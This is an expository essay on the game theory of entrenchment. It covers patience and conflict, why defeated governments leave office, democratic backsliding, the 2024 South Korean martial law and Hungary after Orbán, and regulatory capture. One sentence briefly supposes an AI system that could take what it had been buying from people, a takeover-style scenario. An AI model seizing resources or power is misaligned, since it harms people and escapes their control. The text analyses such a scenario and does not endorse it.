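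The result reverses because the loser of a fight can never retaliate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the victim of a breach returns in the next round with the same choices as before, so a longer future allows more rounds of punishment. Once a fight has been decided, by a coin toss in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment or a lottery in Tingley's, a longer future gives the winner more rounds in which to collect the prize. The initial cost of fighting also matters because it makes impatient players hold back. If fighting brought an immediate gain as well, they would have as much reason to fight as patient players.

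The First World War may have contained both situations. Tingley cites Robert Axelrod's argument that opposing units in the trenches became more cooperative because they faced each other for so long. Neither unit could eliminate the other, and each could return fire the next day. Their governments, however, were fighting for a lasting advantage. McBride and Skaperdas point out that the war continued long after both sides had learned each other's strength in the trenches, and suggest that the hope of future dominance kept it going. They did not test this interpretation against other explanations.

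Neither experiment included a version in which the loser could recover, so their results can only be compared with ordinary repeated games from other experiments. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of Political Inequality*, Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues (2024) varied how persistent power was within a single experiment. They kept the chance of another round at 87.5%, so their experiment tests the effect of lasting power, not of patience.

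The 288 participants at Purdue University played in groups of three, where each player was either one person or a team of two. In every round, each player chose between a safe 60 points and a joint project. Those who joined the project divided its proceeds according to their political power. If all three joined and had equal power, each earned 110 points. If only one or two joined, those who did earned less than 60. All three players then spent points in a contest for power in the next round.

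In half the sessions, power depended only on what the players had just spent. In the other half, incumbents had an advantage, because a player's existing power multiplied the effect of each point spent. Suppose two players hold 60% and 40% of the power, and both spend 10 points. They would have equal power in the next round without the advantage, but would stay at 60% and 40% with it.

Among individuals, average cooperation was about 51% without the incumbency advantage. The advantage lowered it by 22 percentage points overall and by 27 points from the fifth round on. The effect on teams was smaller, partly because they cooperated less to begin with. Within a match, cooperation fell toward zero when incumbents had the advantage.

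The advantage had little or no effect on how much the players spent in the contest, so they did not simply rush to seize power. Rosokha and colleagues' model suggests instead that small differences in power grow until the weaker players gain too little from the project to keep taking part. Lasting power can therefore destroy cooperation through those who are losing it as well as those who are gaining it, because a partner who expects to keep getting weaker has less and less reason to stay.

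### When trade restores the usual effect

One reply to these models is that rivals often have something to offer each other. A country that destroys its neighbor no longer has to guard the border, but it also loses a customer and a supplier. If that loss is large enough, caring more about the future makes peace more attractive again.

McBride and Skaperdas's condition can be extended to show how large the gains from trade must be for patience to favor peace. Suppose the rivals also gain a combined amount g from trade in every period of peace, and a fight ends this trade for good. In each later period, fighting then saves G in spending but loses g in trade, so caring more about the future makes fighting less attractive only if g exceeds G. With G = 60 and g = 80, fighting leaves the two rivals 20 worse off in every later period. With g = 40, it still saves them 20 per period. Trade then raises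 the δ above which they fight from 1/3 to about 0.78, but greater patience still makes fighting more attractive.

The entrenchment condition gives a similar test for a single player. A very patient player cooperates only if C is at least L, the expected payoff after a breach. With E = 10, P = 1 and a 40% chance of success, L is 4.6. If C = 3 and T = 5, the player breaches however patient it is. If trade adds 2 to the payoff in every period up to and including the breach, C becomes 5 and T becomes 7, and the player cooperates if δ is at least 0.83. Patience then favors cooperation, as it ordinarily does. If success were certain, however, C would have to be at least 10, which means that trading with the other side would have to be worth as much as taking everything it has.

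This reply depends on the victor losing the gains from trade. If a conqueror can seize the mines and force the miners to keep working, trade raises E as well as C, and so restrains the conqueror less. A patient player will also consider how long the trade will last, because a profitable partnership that the player expects to end in five years adds little to C over a long future. The same reasoning would apply to trade between people and an AI system that could take what it had been buying.

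Trade can even make matters worse if it mainly makes both sides richer. In Skaperdas and Syropoulos' model, larger resources and faster growth both increase the waste from conflict. Wealth adds to the temptation to breach if a victor could capture it, but reduces that temptation if it exists only as long as the other side is free and willing to cooperate.

Enforceable agreements would address the problem more directly. If the rivals could sign a binding treaty to limit their arms, peace would no longer require constant spending, so victory would save them little. McBride and Skaperdas expect patient parties to have more reason to build the courts and other institutions that make such agreements possible, since these are also expensive at first and bring benefits later. Patience can therefore encourage people to invest in restraining power as well as in seizing it, but the restraints have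 to be in place before someone has a good chance of winning permanently.

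## Why do elected governments usually give up power, and when do they refuse?

A government that has just lost an election still commands the army and the police. It could declare the count fraudulent and stay, and no higher authority in the country could force it out. Yet governments in established democracies almost always leave. Elections are the best-studied case in which people could keep power by breaking the rules once.

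Democracy is self-enforcing when everyone able to break its rules does better by keeping them. Political scientists have three main explanations for this: losers may expect to win again, citizens may be able to join forces against a ruler who refuses to leave office, and citizens may learn from elections when to do so.

### Losing now to win later

Adam Przeworski put forward the first explanation in *Democracy and the Market* (1991), that a party accepts defeat because it has a good enough chance of winning a later election. Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, turned this argument into a small model. Two parties, the rich and the poor, compete to control a government worth 1 per period. The rich win each election with probability p. Either party can instead use violence to take power for good, and the rich would succeed with probability q. The fight would destroy a share α of what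 the government is worth from then on.

For the rich, elections are worth p/(1 − δ) and violence is worth (1 − α)q/(1 − δ). The poor make the same comparison with their own chances, 1 − p and 1 − q. Both parties prefer elections if

(1 − α)q ≤ p ≤ (1 − α)q + α

Each party's chance at the polls must therefore be close enough to its chance in a fight. Suppose the rich control the army, so that their chance of winning a fight, q, is 90%, and a fight would destroy a fifth of the prize. Democracy survives only if the rich win between 72% and 92% of elections. If they expect to win just 30%, they will choose violence unless it would destroy at least two thirds of the prize. Patience makes no difference in this model, because δ drops out of the comparison.

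A party that loses an election usually keeps some benefits, such as seats in parliament and the freedom to campaign. Suppose that for a very patient party, office is worth 10 per period, opposition 2 and a failed power grab 0, while a successful grab brings permanent office. If the party has an even chance of winning each later election, accepting defeat yields an average of 6 per period, so a grab is worthwhile only if it is more than 60% likely to succeed. If the party expects its rival to entrench itself, leaving a 10% chance of return at each election, the average drops to 2.8 and the threshold to 28%.

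| Chance of winning each later election | Average payoff from complying | A grab pays if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 60% |
| 30% | 4.4 | 44% |
| 10% | 2.8 | 28% |
| 0 | 2 | 20% |

A breach is therefore more attractive to a party that fears one from its rival, even if it isn't certain the rival will commit one, as was true of Wiseman's firms. A party that sees a 50% chance of its rival entrenching itself expects to win 30% of later elections on average, so its threshold is 44%. If the rival knows this, it has more reason to entrench itself once in office, because it can no longer count on the party to leave peacefully next time.

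These figures are for a party that weighs all future terms equally. A party that has just lost must spend the next term in opposition before it can win again, so impatience makes compliance less attractive. If it discounts the future by 10% a year and terms last four years, the 60% threshold falls to about 46%. Making defeat less painful raises the threshold. If opposition were worth 5, the patient party's threshold would be 75%, which is one argument for constitutions that lower the stakes of politics.

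Fearon objects that this account doesn't explain why anyone would hold elections. If their purpose is to give each side a turn, a weighted coin toss would work better, because the parties could set its odds to match their chances in a fight. If they can divide the benefits of government, they could avoid taking turns by letting one side govern and share the proceeds. Przeworski had already answered in 2005 that no agreement can cover everything a ruler might decide, so the parties settle what they can and take turns deciding the rest. Fearon is not persuaded and calls elections "bizarrely elaborate" for a device that only randomizes who governs.

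### How citizens know when to resist

The second explanation gives citizens a larger part. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) argues that citizens face a coordination problem in keeping officials within their limits. As Fearon describes the model, two social groups agree to rebel together if the ruler violates the rights of either, but the ruler can abuse one group and leave the other alone.

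Suppose it takes both groups to remove the ruler, and each group loses 1 by rebelling. The ruler has just violated the rights of group A. If group B refuses to help, A will not help B later, and B expects the ruler to take 3 from it in half of all later periods. B does better to join the rebellion if δ is at least 0.4. If the ruler also offers B a one-time bribe of 2 to stay at home, the required δ rises to about 0.67. Fear of losing future cooperation therefore still matters, but it operates between the two groups of citizens, who can restrain the ruler only if they can rely on each other.

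The groups in Weingast's model can see what the ruler has done, an assumption that Fearon's 2006 paper drops. In each period, the ruler decides how much of the country's resources to give each citizen and keeps the rest. Citizens can protest at some personal sacrifice, and the ruler falls if enough of them do. But if citizens see only their own share, someone who receives nothing can't tell whether others have also received nothing and are ready to protest. When the rest of the population also can't see small protests, the only equilibria are dictatorships in which the ruler keeps everything.

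If a ruler cancels a scheduled election or openly rigs it, all citizens learn of it at once, and each knows that the others know. The result of a fair election also combines what citizens have separately seen of the ruler's performance. Without elections, citizens would sometimes have to rebel against an honest ruler. A farmer whose income falls may not know whether theft or drought is to blame, and if citizens never rebelled after a bad year, a ruler could steal and blame the weather. Elections let citizens reserve rebellion for a ruler who loses and refuses to leave.

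The published version of *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2011) considers two threats to this arrangement, one of which is a ruling faction that controls the army and may prefer to fight after losing an election. The winners might offer to pay it to leave, but they may have no reason to keep paying once it has disarmed. A party system in which today's losers may win later can solve this problem, as in Przeworski's explanation. But voters then have less control over politicians, because a party that can expect to return to office has less to fear from losing it.

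The other threat is subtle fraud. If an incumbent changes a few percent of the votes, citizens see no clear violation and may not resist together. Fearon shows that organizations able to observe and announce the extent of public discontent can make hidden fraud less useful, because citizens may still rebel after a rigged victory. The incumbent may then prefer to commit to fair elections rather than face occasional damaging rebellions.

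### Breaking the rules in small steps

A government can also avoid giving a clear signal by never breaking the rules in one conspicuous act. In democratic backsliding, an elected government gradually removes the means of holding it to account or voting it out. It might replace election officials one year, buy up newspapers the next, and redraw electoral districts the year after.

Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, sort formal models of backsliding by who restrains the government and what it gains. Voters may restrain it, or other institutions such as courts and legislatures may. It may gain a better chance of staying in office, or more freedom to make policy while there. Whether polarization or a leader's popularity makes backsliding more likely depends on which of these situations a model describes.

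In their general framework, opposing a step is costly for an institution such as a court, and may fail. This helps explain why governments can succeed by taking small steps. Suppose opposing any step costs a court 1 and succeeds half the time. If a government tries to do 15 units of damage in one step, opposition costs 1 and prevents 7.5 on average, so the court opposes it. If the government divides the same damage equally into ten steps, opposing all of them costs 10 and still prevents only 7.5 on average, so the court does better to let each step pass.

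A failed step may also do the government little harm. If a court strikes down its new media law, it can draft another, whereas a general whose coup fails goes to prison. In the entrenchment condition, the payoff after failure is then close to C instead of P. If it equals C and the step itself has no downside, q* is zero, so even a tiny chance of entrenchment makes the attempt worthwhile. The steps can also be safer in total. If each of ten steps has a 3% chance of provoking decisive resistance, the government completes all ten about 74% of the time.

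In *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities* (2019; final version 2023), Luo and Przeworski ask why people who stand to lose from backsliding do not stop it in time. In their model, as Grillo and colleagues describe it, the chance that an incumbent stays in office after losing voters' support starts at zero and rises with each step of backsliding. Voters in the model do not value democracy for its own sake, but they value being able to replace a bad government with a better one.

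Voters face a difficult choice when the incumbent takes a step that makes it easier to ignore an election defeat, but the challenger is worse. Keeping the incumbent brings better policies now but makes it harder to choose someone better later. If the incumbent's chance of ignoring a defeat starts at zero and rises by 20 percentage points with each step, voters who change their minds after three steps have only a 40% chance of removing the incumbent.

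Democracy can fail in two ways in this model:

- Under what Luo and Przeworski call populism, voters like the incumbent so much more than the likely challengers that they knowingly accept each step.
- Under polarization, voters oppose the incumbent whoever the challenger is. The incumbent can then stay only by backsliding, and voters who expect this have even more reason to oppose them.

Democracy is safe from backsliding when opposing politicians are neither very attractive nor very unattractive to voters. Even then, voters have to let more appealing incumbents gain some security in office, because incumbents who can expect to keep power fairly have less to gain by cheating.

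Polarization can also weaken resistance among voters who value democracy. In a 2020 model by Milan Svolik that Grillo and colleagues review, informed voters dislike electoral manipulation, but those with extreme policy preferences tolerate it if the manipulator will deliver the policies they want. Matthew Graham and Svolik measured this trade-off in *Democracy in America?* (2020), an experiment in which Americans chose between invented candidates. Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7% of their vote share. In contests that resembled real ones in the candidates' parties and policies, they lost only about 3.5%. A loss of that size could decide a close race, but a candidate with a comfortable lead could still win.

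Citizens may also disagree about whether a step breaks the rules. Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, argues that even lawful acts can do damage if not everyone knows they are lawful. Some citizens protest while others accept the act. Both sides may be sincere, but each begins to suspect that the other cares more about party than about democracy. When a clear violation comes later, fewer people expect others to join them in resisting it. A would-be autocrat therefore has a reason to commit acts of doubtful legitimacy, even when they bring no other advantage.

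Resistance to an illiberal politician is hard to time. Kaufman (2025), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, points out that many groups could form a coalition against the politician early on, but the danger is then unclear and rival parties have little reason to unite. By the time the danger is obvious, potential coalition members have more to gain by joining the politician, and the opposition has fewer institutions left to use.

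### How often power changes hands

Giving up office after an election is a fairly recent practice. In *Why Bother with Elections?* (2018), Przeworski counts 544 changes of power through elections and 577 through coups between 1788 and 2008.

About half of coup attempts succeed. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) identifies 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. An even chance is below the 60% threshold in the worked example, but well above the 28% threshold for a party that expects its rival to entrench itself. People presumably attempt coups when they think their chances are good, so a typical government or general might do much worse. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so their figures do not measure how long the gain lasts.

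In a self-coup, or *autogolpe*, a leader who already holds office seizes powers that belong to other institutions. Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, mention four cases. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte held power for about 19 years after his self-coup in France in 1851, and Adolf Hitler for 12 after the Enabling Act of 1933. Ferdinand Marcos lasted 14 years after declaring martial law in the Philippines in 1972, and Alberto Fujimori eight after closing Peru's congress in 1992. It took defeat in war to remove the first two. Marcos fell to mass protests after a fraudulent election, much as Fearon's model would suggest. Because all four cases are famous successes, they don't show how often self-coups succeed.

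The main danger to democracies has shifted from military coups to takeovers by elected leaders. Brownlee and Miao studied 235 periods of electoral democracy between 1920 and 2019. They estimate that since 2000 the yearly chance of a coup has fallen by 0.9 percentage points while the chance of a takeover by the elected executive has risen by 0.6 points, so the total risk has fallen slightly.

Wealth makes a much larger difference. By their estimates, an average electoral democracy with a yearly income of $1,000 per person has slightly more than a one-in-three chance of lasting 20 years. The chance is 60% at $5,000, 75% at $10,000 and 97% at $20,000. These figures exclude income from oil and similar resources, which a ruler can capture more easily. Kaufman cites Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who suggest that economic development creates companies, cities and a middle class with resources of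 their own, making it harder for a leader to control everyone who might resist. The correlation alone does not establish that this is the cause.

### How often backsliding ends democracy

Researchers disagree about how dangerous backsliding is. Brownlee and Miao found 30 democratic periods with backsliding between 2000 and 2019, only eight of which ended in breakdown. Another 20 democracies broke down without backsliding first. By contrast, *How democracies prevail* (2021) reports that only about one in five democracies avoids breakdown once a substantial decline has begun. Kaufman's list falls in between, with 12 of 24 backsliding democracies becoming electoral autocracies, where elections continue but no longer meet democratic standards.

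How often democracies appear to break down depends on where researchers draw the line between a damaged democracy and an autocracy. Kaufman counts Hungary under Viktor Orbán, prime minister from 2010 to 2026, as an electoral autocracy, which makes it evidence of breakdown. Brownlee and Miao treated it in 2022 as still a democracy, though one whose leader flouted its norms, and therefore as evidence that democracies survive.

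Democratic breakdown is often temporary. V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that scores countries' political institutions, finds that in the last 30 years democracy returned through a "U-turn" in 54% of breakdown cases. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) defines a U-turn as a period of decline that soon leads to renewed democratization. Most U-turns are fairly quick, with the decline reversed within about five years of its start on average.

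Keeping a restored democracy is harder. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?*, cites research showing that about 90% of democracies that turned toward autocracy and back in the last 30 years began another autocratic episode within five years. Full recovery is also rare. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, found that only four of 25 countries with backsliding since 1990 had regained their original quality of democracy, three of them too recently to count as lasting recoveries.

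These figures suggest that h, the yearly chance of losing power in the entrenchment condition, is often well above zero for rulers who dismantle democracy. But a ruler's departure does not return the country to the old game, because laws, appointments and mutual suspicion can outlast the person who created them, and the next government may find them useful.

### South Korea's failed martial law

South Korea is a recent case of a sudden, conspicuous breach. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on late-night television on December 3, 2024. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) recounts how lawmakers broke through a blockade of heavily armed soldiers and police at the National Assembly and voted to repeal the measure. Yoon's cabinet lifted it within hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and his rival Lee Jae Myung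 won an early presidential election.

A declaration on national television is close to the public signal in Fearon's theory. Everyone learned of it at the same moment, and lawmakers had an obvious place to gather and a legal way to end martial law. Yoon had apparently hoped for a more ambiguous situation. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026), prosecutors accused him of sending drones over Pyongyang around October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. The appeals court agreed that he had approved the operation for that purpose. If North Korea had responded with force, many citizens might have thought martial law justified, which would have made resistance harder to coordinate. Ingham describes this kind of division, though nobody can know whether it would have saved Yoon.

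The courts have punished Yoon severely. In February 2026, a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection, and he appealed. In July, the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for offences that included bypassing his cabinet and using presidential guards to resist arrest. On December 4, an appeals court reduced his sentence in the drone case from 30 years to 23, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). His former defense minister also received 23 years, and the former head of military counterintelligence received ten.

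The prospect of such sentences did not deter Yoon. He may have overestimated his chance of success, or expected to escape punishment if he failed. He had some reason to expect the latter. A South Korean court sentenced Chun Doo-hwan, the general who seized power in 1979 and 1980, to death in 1996, but the government pardoned him the next year. Like any punishment that others must keep enforcing, a life sentence deters only to the extent that the offender expects it to last.

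### Hungary after Orbán

Over 16 years, Viktor Orbán's government changed Hungary's courts, media and electoral rules but kept holding elections. On April 12, 2026, it lost one to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. *Elections in Hungary* (2026), from the Warsaw research center OSW, reports that Tisza won 53% of the vote to 38% for Orbán's coalition, with almost all votes counted. Orbán conceded that night. RFE/RL's *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban* quotes him calling the result "painful for us, but clear".

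The electoral system magnified this defeat because it gives the winning party a large bonus in seats. The bonus had favored Orbán's party, Fidesz, while it was the largest, but in 2026 it gave Tisza 71% of the seats, more than the two thirds needed to amend the constitution. Rules that strengthen whichever party is ahead are an unreliable way to entrench a government, because they equally help a challenger who overtakes it.

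The size of the defeat may also explain why Orbán accepted it. Subtle fraud can hide a loss of one or two points, but it can hardly hide a loss of 15. After such a result, everyone also knows that most voters wanted a change. A narrow defeat would have been a harder test of his willingness to leave.

Hungary's experience shows that even temporary entrenchment can be valuable. If an entrenched ruler can expect to last 16 years, the yearly chance of losing power is about 6%. With the values used earlier (E = 10 and δ = 0.9), q* rises from about 20% for permanent entrenchment to 31%. A ruler who expected to leave eventually would still attempt entrenchment if the chance of success were above 31%.

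Magyar's government now has to dismantle the old system without making future losers more afraid of defeat. An amendment in June limited prime ministers to eight years. OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) notes that the limit applies retroactively, which in practice bars Orbán from returning to the post. In July, parliament passed another amendment that ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, an Orbán ally. The July amendment also limits lawmakers to 12 years and makes Constitutional Court judges retire at 70, according to The Straits Times' *Hungary’s Orban-allied president signs law change ending his term in office* (2026). Sulyok signed it, but his removal raised concerns about the rule of law.

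These changes have opposing effects. Term limits apply to Magyar as well as Orbán, so they make it harder for any one leader to become entrenched. But a leader who sees a defeated predecessor lose any chance of return has less reason to accept defeat, as in the worked example, where the threshold for a power grab fell from 60% to 28%. Fidesz can still compete in elections, so the party has a better chance of returning to power than its leader does.

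Leaving everything in place would also be risky. Voters could remove Orbán but not the people he had appointed. Scheppele warns that many officials who can block the new government are still in their posts, and that most public institutions have changed beyond easy repair.

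## How can capturing a regulator remove the punishment for later breaches?

To escape punishment, a company needs enough influence over only the few officials who decide whether to inspect it, fine it or withdraw its license. Suppose a chemical plant could save money by dumping waste in a river. Ordinarily an inspector would notice, and the plant would lose more in fines than it had saved. If the owners first win over the inspectors, the plant can dump waste year after year without being fined.

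Regulatory capture is when a regulator serves the interests of those it regulates instead of the public's. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in his 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". He argued that industries acquire regulation for themselves and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit, whereas many people had assumed that governments regulate industries to correct market failures, such as pollution or monopoly. His examples included state weight limits for trucks and licenses required for certain occupations. The article is now almost a synonym for regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

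### Telling capture apart from lobbying

Companies lobby regulators all the time, and this is not capture when the company is right or when the lobbying fails. If a drug company shows an agency that a required test is useless, and the agency drops it, the company and its patients both gain. The company might also argue against a useful test, only for the agency to keep it.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a consistent or repeated shift of regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's, which the industry brings about on purpose. They ask anyone who claims to have found it to do three things:

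- State what the public interest requires, in a form that others could show to be wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted.
- Show that the industry meant to cause this shift, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Many well-known claims of regulatory capture lack sufficient evidence. In 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railroads' view as it aged, and thought it wise "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted.

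Evidence that an industry benefits from a rule is not enough to prove capture either. Once large American firms had paid to meet a federal limit on cotton dust, they stopped asking the government to change it. The economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued the rule because it kept newcomers out. But the rule may also have survived because the public supported it, or because American law is hard to change. Another economist, Roger Noll, argued more generally that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some.

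Carpenter and Moss think the best-documented case of capture is probably the now-defunct Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the American airline business. Critics told Congress in 1975 that such agencies generally used their discretion in favor of the companies they regulated. But even here, proof that the airlines' own efforts caused the board's policies is still elusive. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition of capture "exceptionally demanding", mainly because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one answer is to compare what an agency does with what the law it administers was meant to achieve. That works well for an agency that neglects its duties, but not where the industry shaped the law itself.

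A strict standard for proving capture will miss some real cases, since firms that improperly influence officials try not to leave evidence. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think false diagnoses are now far more common. But a firm deciding whether to commit a breach needs to know only whether the regulator will punish it, not whether outsiders could prove capture.

### Capture as a form of entrenchment

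With the payoffs used earlier, a firm earns C = 3 per period by obeying the rules, T = 5 when it breaks them, and P = 1 while the regulator punishes it. A firm that captures its regulator can keep earning 5 in every period. The payoff from entrenchment, E, then equals T, and the ceiling on q*, the highest chance of success at which even a very patient firm still obeys, is

(C − P)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 50%.

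A firm that captures its regulator earns less than 5 if it has to keep paying for its influence or if the regulator still punishes some breaches. It can earn more than 5 if it also persuades the regulator to shut out its rivals.

| What the captured regulator provides | E | q* at δ = 0.9 | Ceiling on q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment, but influence costs 1 per period | 4 | 59% | 67% |
| No punishment | 5 | 44% | 50% |
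| No punishment and fewer rivals | 7 | 30% | 33% |
| No punishment and no rivals | 10 | 20% | 22% |

Stigler was mainly concerned with regulators who keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss say recent worries are mostly about "corrosive capture", in which firms get regulators to weaken rules or stop enforcing them. A firm that does this gains by avoiding costs, so its E may be close to T. If it also gains a protected monopoly, it has more to lose from reform and more money to resist it with.

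These figures assume that the firm breaks the rules at once and is punished if its attempt at capture fails. In practice, it can obey the rules while it lobbies and break them only after it has succeeded. Lobbying is usually legal, so if the attempt fails, the firm loses little more than the money it spent. Suppose the firm earns 3 per period until it succeeds and 5 per period afterwards. At δ = 0.9, capturing the regulator is worth 18, so even a 10% chance of success is worth 1.8, more than half of what the firm earns per period by obeying the rules. At δ = 0.99, the same 10% chance is worth 19.8. As with the costly coup, a firm that cares more about the future has more reason to pay for lasting power.

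### How firms gain influence over regulators

Money is the most obvious way to capture a regulator. A firm can bribe officials, or give to the campaigns of the politicians who appoint them and set their budgets. It can also offer well-paid jobs to officials who may leave soon, a practice known as the revolving door. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications regulator who cast a pivotal vote in a series of decisions that favored the industry, and left just over a year later to become a vice president at a regulated company. They consider capture plausible in such cases, but this sequence of events does not prove it, because the official may have voted the same way without any thought of a job.

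*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews models of the revolving door alongside two less visible channels, information and coercion. Regulators often learn about a product or factory from the company responsible for it. The company can withhold bad news, or supply so many favorable studies that the agency has no time to check them. It can do this without corrupting anyone, and the regulator may sincerely believe the company is safe.

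Threats can be cheaper than bribes, because a firm has to pay a bribe whenever it wants a favor but doesn't have to carry out a threat that works. It might threaten to sue the agency, campaign against its budget or attack an official's reputation. Even an official who wants to enforce the law may then decide that a case is not worth the trouble.

Repeated contact can also lead regulators to see the world as the industry does, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. This is especially hard to tell apart from honest persuasion, and Engstrom (2013) warns that accounts of capture without material rewards begin to resemble an ordinary contest of ideas. Carpenter and Moss therefore apply the same standard to cultural capture as to other kinds, counting a change in intellectual fashion only if firms deliberately brought it about for their own benefit and it harmed the public.

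Finally, a firm can have the law rewritten. Legislators might narrow an agency's mandate, move its powers to a friendlier agency or forbid local governments to act. This lasts longer than winning over one official, because a successor inherits the same law. Carpenter and Moss think it plausible that once lawmakers have tilted a statute toward an industry, others will find it very hard to turn the agency back toward the public interest. A new law can also change what counts as a breach. If it permits a firm to dump waste, even an honest inspector can't punish the firm for doing so.

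### When defeating the law is cheaper than obeying it

Abreu showed that the worst credible punishment limits deterrence in a repeated game. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) finds a similar limit in law enforcement. An offender can pay the penalty or spend money on "subversion", the paper's term for tactics such as bribing or intimidating judges and regulators and delaying a case for years. The offender chooses subversion when it costs less than the penalty, so raising the penalty further adds no deterrence.

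In their model, a judge or regulator gains something from enforcing the law, such as a better career or a clear conscience. The firm can build up the means to hurt that person, for example by hiring lawyers or making political allies. Once it can do at least as much harm as the enforcer would gain from punishing it, the enforcer gives in. The cost of subversion, X, is what the firm has to spend to reach that point.

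Suppose a factory can buy safety equipment for 10, which cuts the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%. The government can choose among three rules, and each needs a different fine to make the factory buy the equipment:

- Under strict liability, the factory pays after any accident. The equipment saves it a tenth of the fine on average, so the fine must be at least 100.
- Under a negligence rule, the factory pays after an accident only if it had not bought the equipment. Without the equipment it has a 20% chance of paying, so the fine must be at least 50.
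- Under regulation, an inspector checks for the equipment whether or not there has been an accident. If the inspector has a 50% chance of noticing that it is missing, a fine of 20 is enough.

A rule works only if the fine it needs is no higher than X:

| Cost of subversion (X) | Regulation (fine of 20) | Negligence (fine of 50) | Strict liability (fine of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
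| 30 | Works | Fails | Fails |
| 60 | Works | Works | Fails |
| 120 | Works | Works | Works |

Frequent small fines are therefore harder to defeat than rare large ones. One disadvantage of regulation is that inspectors in the model can't tell which factories the equipment would make safer, so they make all of them buy it. Where X is very low, Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that having no rule may be best, since firms would spend money defeating it and still cause the same harm.

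The factory can combine the channels of influence described above. If it also controls what the inspector learns, and so reduces the chance of detection from 50% to 10%, the fine needed for regulation to work rises from 20 to 100, and regulation becomes as easy to defeat as strict liability.

The factory's size matters even more. A factory ten times as large would need ten times as much equipment, so the three fines would have to be 200, 500 and 1,000. But a judge or inspector may be no harder to bribe or frighten. If X stays at 60, all three rules fail. The larger factory also spends less on subversion per unit of output, which gives it an advantage over smaller competitors and a reason to grow.

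Glaeser and Shleifer use this to explain why the United States turned from lawsuits to regulation between 1887 and 1917. A survey in 1832 found only 106 manufacturing firms with assets above $100,000, but by 1917, 278 firms had more than $20 million in assets. Industrial accidents were killing about 35,000 people a year by 1900, but the families of workers who died received an average of only eight months' pay, and about 40% received nothing. Large companies had better lawyers and more political influence than injured workers, and some bribed judges, juries and legislators. The companies also had good reason to fight small claims, because one loss could set a precedent for thousands of others.

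The model fits this history, but Glaeser and Shleifer do not measure how much it cost to subvert a court or a regulator. They rely partly on the muckrakers, journalists of the period who set out to expose corruption. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* disputes their conclusion that the switch to regulation was efficient, arguing that firms can subvert regulators as well as courts and that neither regulation nor litigation is always better. The limit on penalties holds despite this objection, because it applies to any enforcer a firm can pay to subvert.

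### What firms gained by capturing states

The best measurements of what capture is worth come from the former Soviet bloc, where governments in the 1990s were writing new laws and handing out state property at the same time. *Seize the State, Seize the Day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) uses a 1999 survey of managers and owners at nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries. It defines state capture as making private payments to officials to shape laws and regulations. It uses "administrative corruption" for paying an official to overlook an existing rule, and "influence" for shaping the rules without paying.

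The survey asked firms how badly they had been affected by the sale of parliamentary votes, presidential decrees and court decisions, by illicit party funding, and by the misuse of central bank money. In 11 countries, including Russia, Ukraine and Bulgaria, more than a quarter of firms reported a significant effect. Hellman and colleagues classed these as high-capture economies. They also identified "captor firms", which admitted paying officials to influence the content of laws or regulations.

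Where capture was common, it benefited captor firms and harmed others. *State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann's later submission to a South African inquiry, reports that captor firms in high-capture economies grew more than twice as fast as other firms. They were also more than five times as likely to say that their property rights had become more secure. But firms in these economies grew at less than half the rate of those in low-capture economies, and Hellman and colleagues estimate that widespread capture reduced the growth of the whole business sector by about ten percentage points over three years.

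In the low-capture economies, captor firms did worse than other firms. Buying a law is apparently worth little where few officials have laws to sell, or where others can easily undo the purchase. In the entrenchment condition, the same payment brought a high E in the high-capture economies and a low E in the low-capture ones.

The captors were more often new private companies with weak legal protection than the most powerful firms. Large companies left over from the communist period often had influence already and did not need to pay for it, while the new companies bought from officials the security that the state did not give everyone. New firms with insecure property rights were almost twice as likely to become captors as those with better protection. Some firms may therefore capture officials because they fear what better-connected rivals will do to them, much as a player in the earlier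 model breaches first to avoid becoming a victim.

These are correlations, and some of the difference in growth may arise because fast-growing firms can better afford to pay officials. The firms also had to estimate how much other firms' bribery had hurt them, which they could only partly know. A low score could also hide a different problem. Belarus and Uzbekistan counted as low-capture, probably because their authoritarian governments had left few private businesses strong enough to capture anything.

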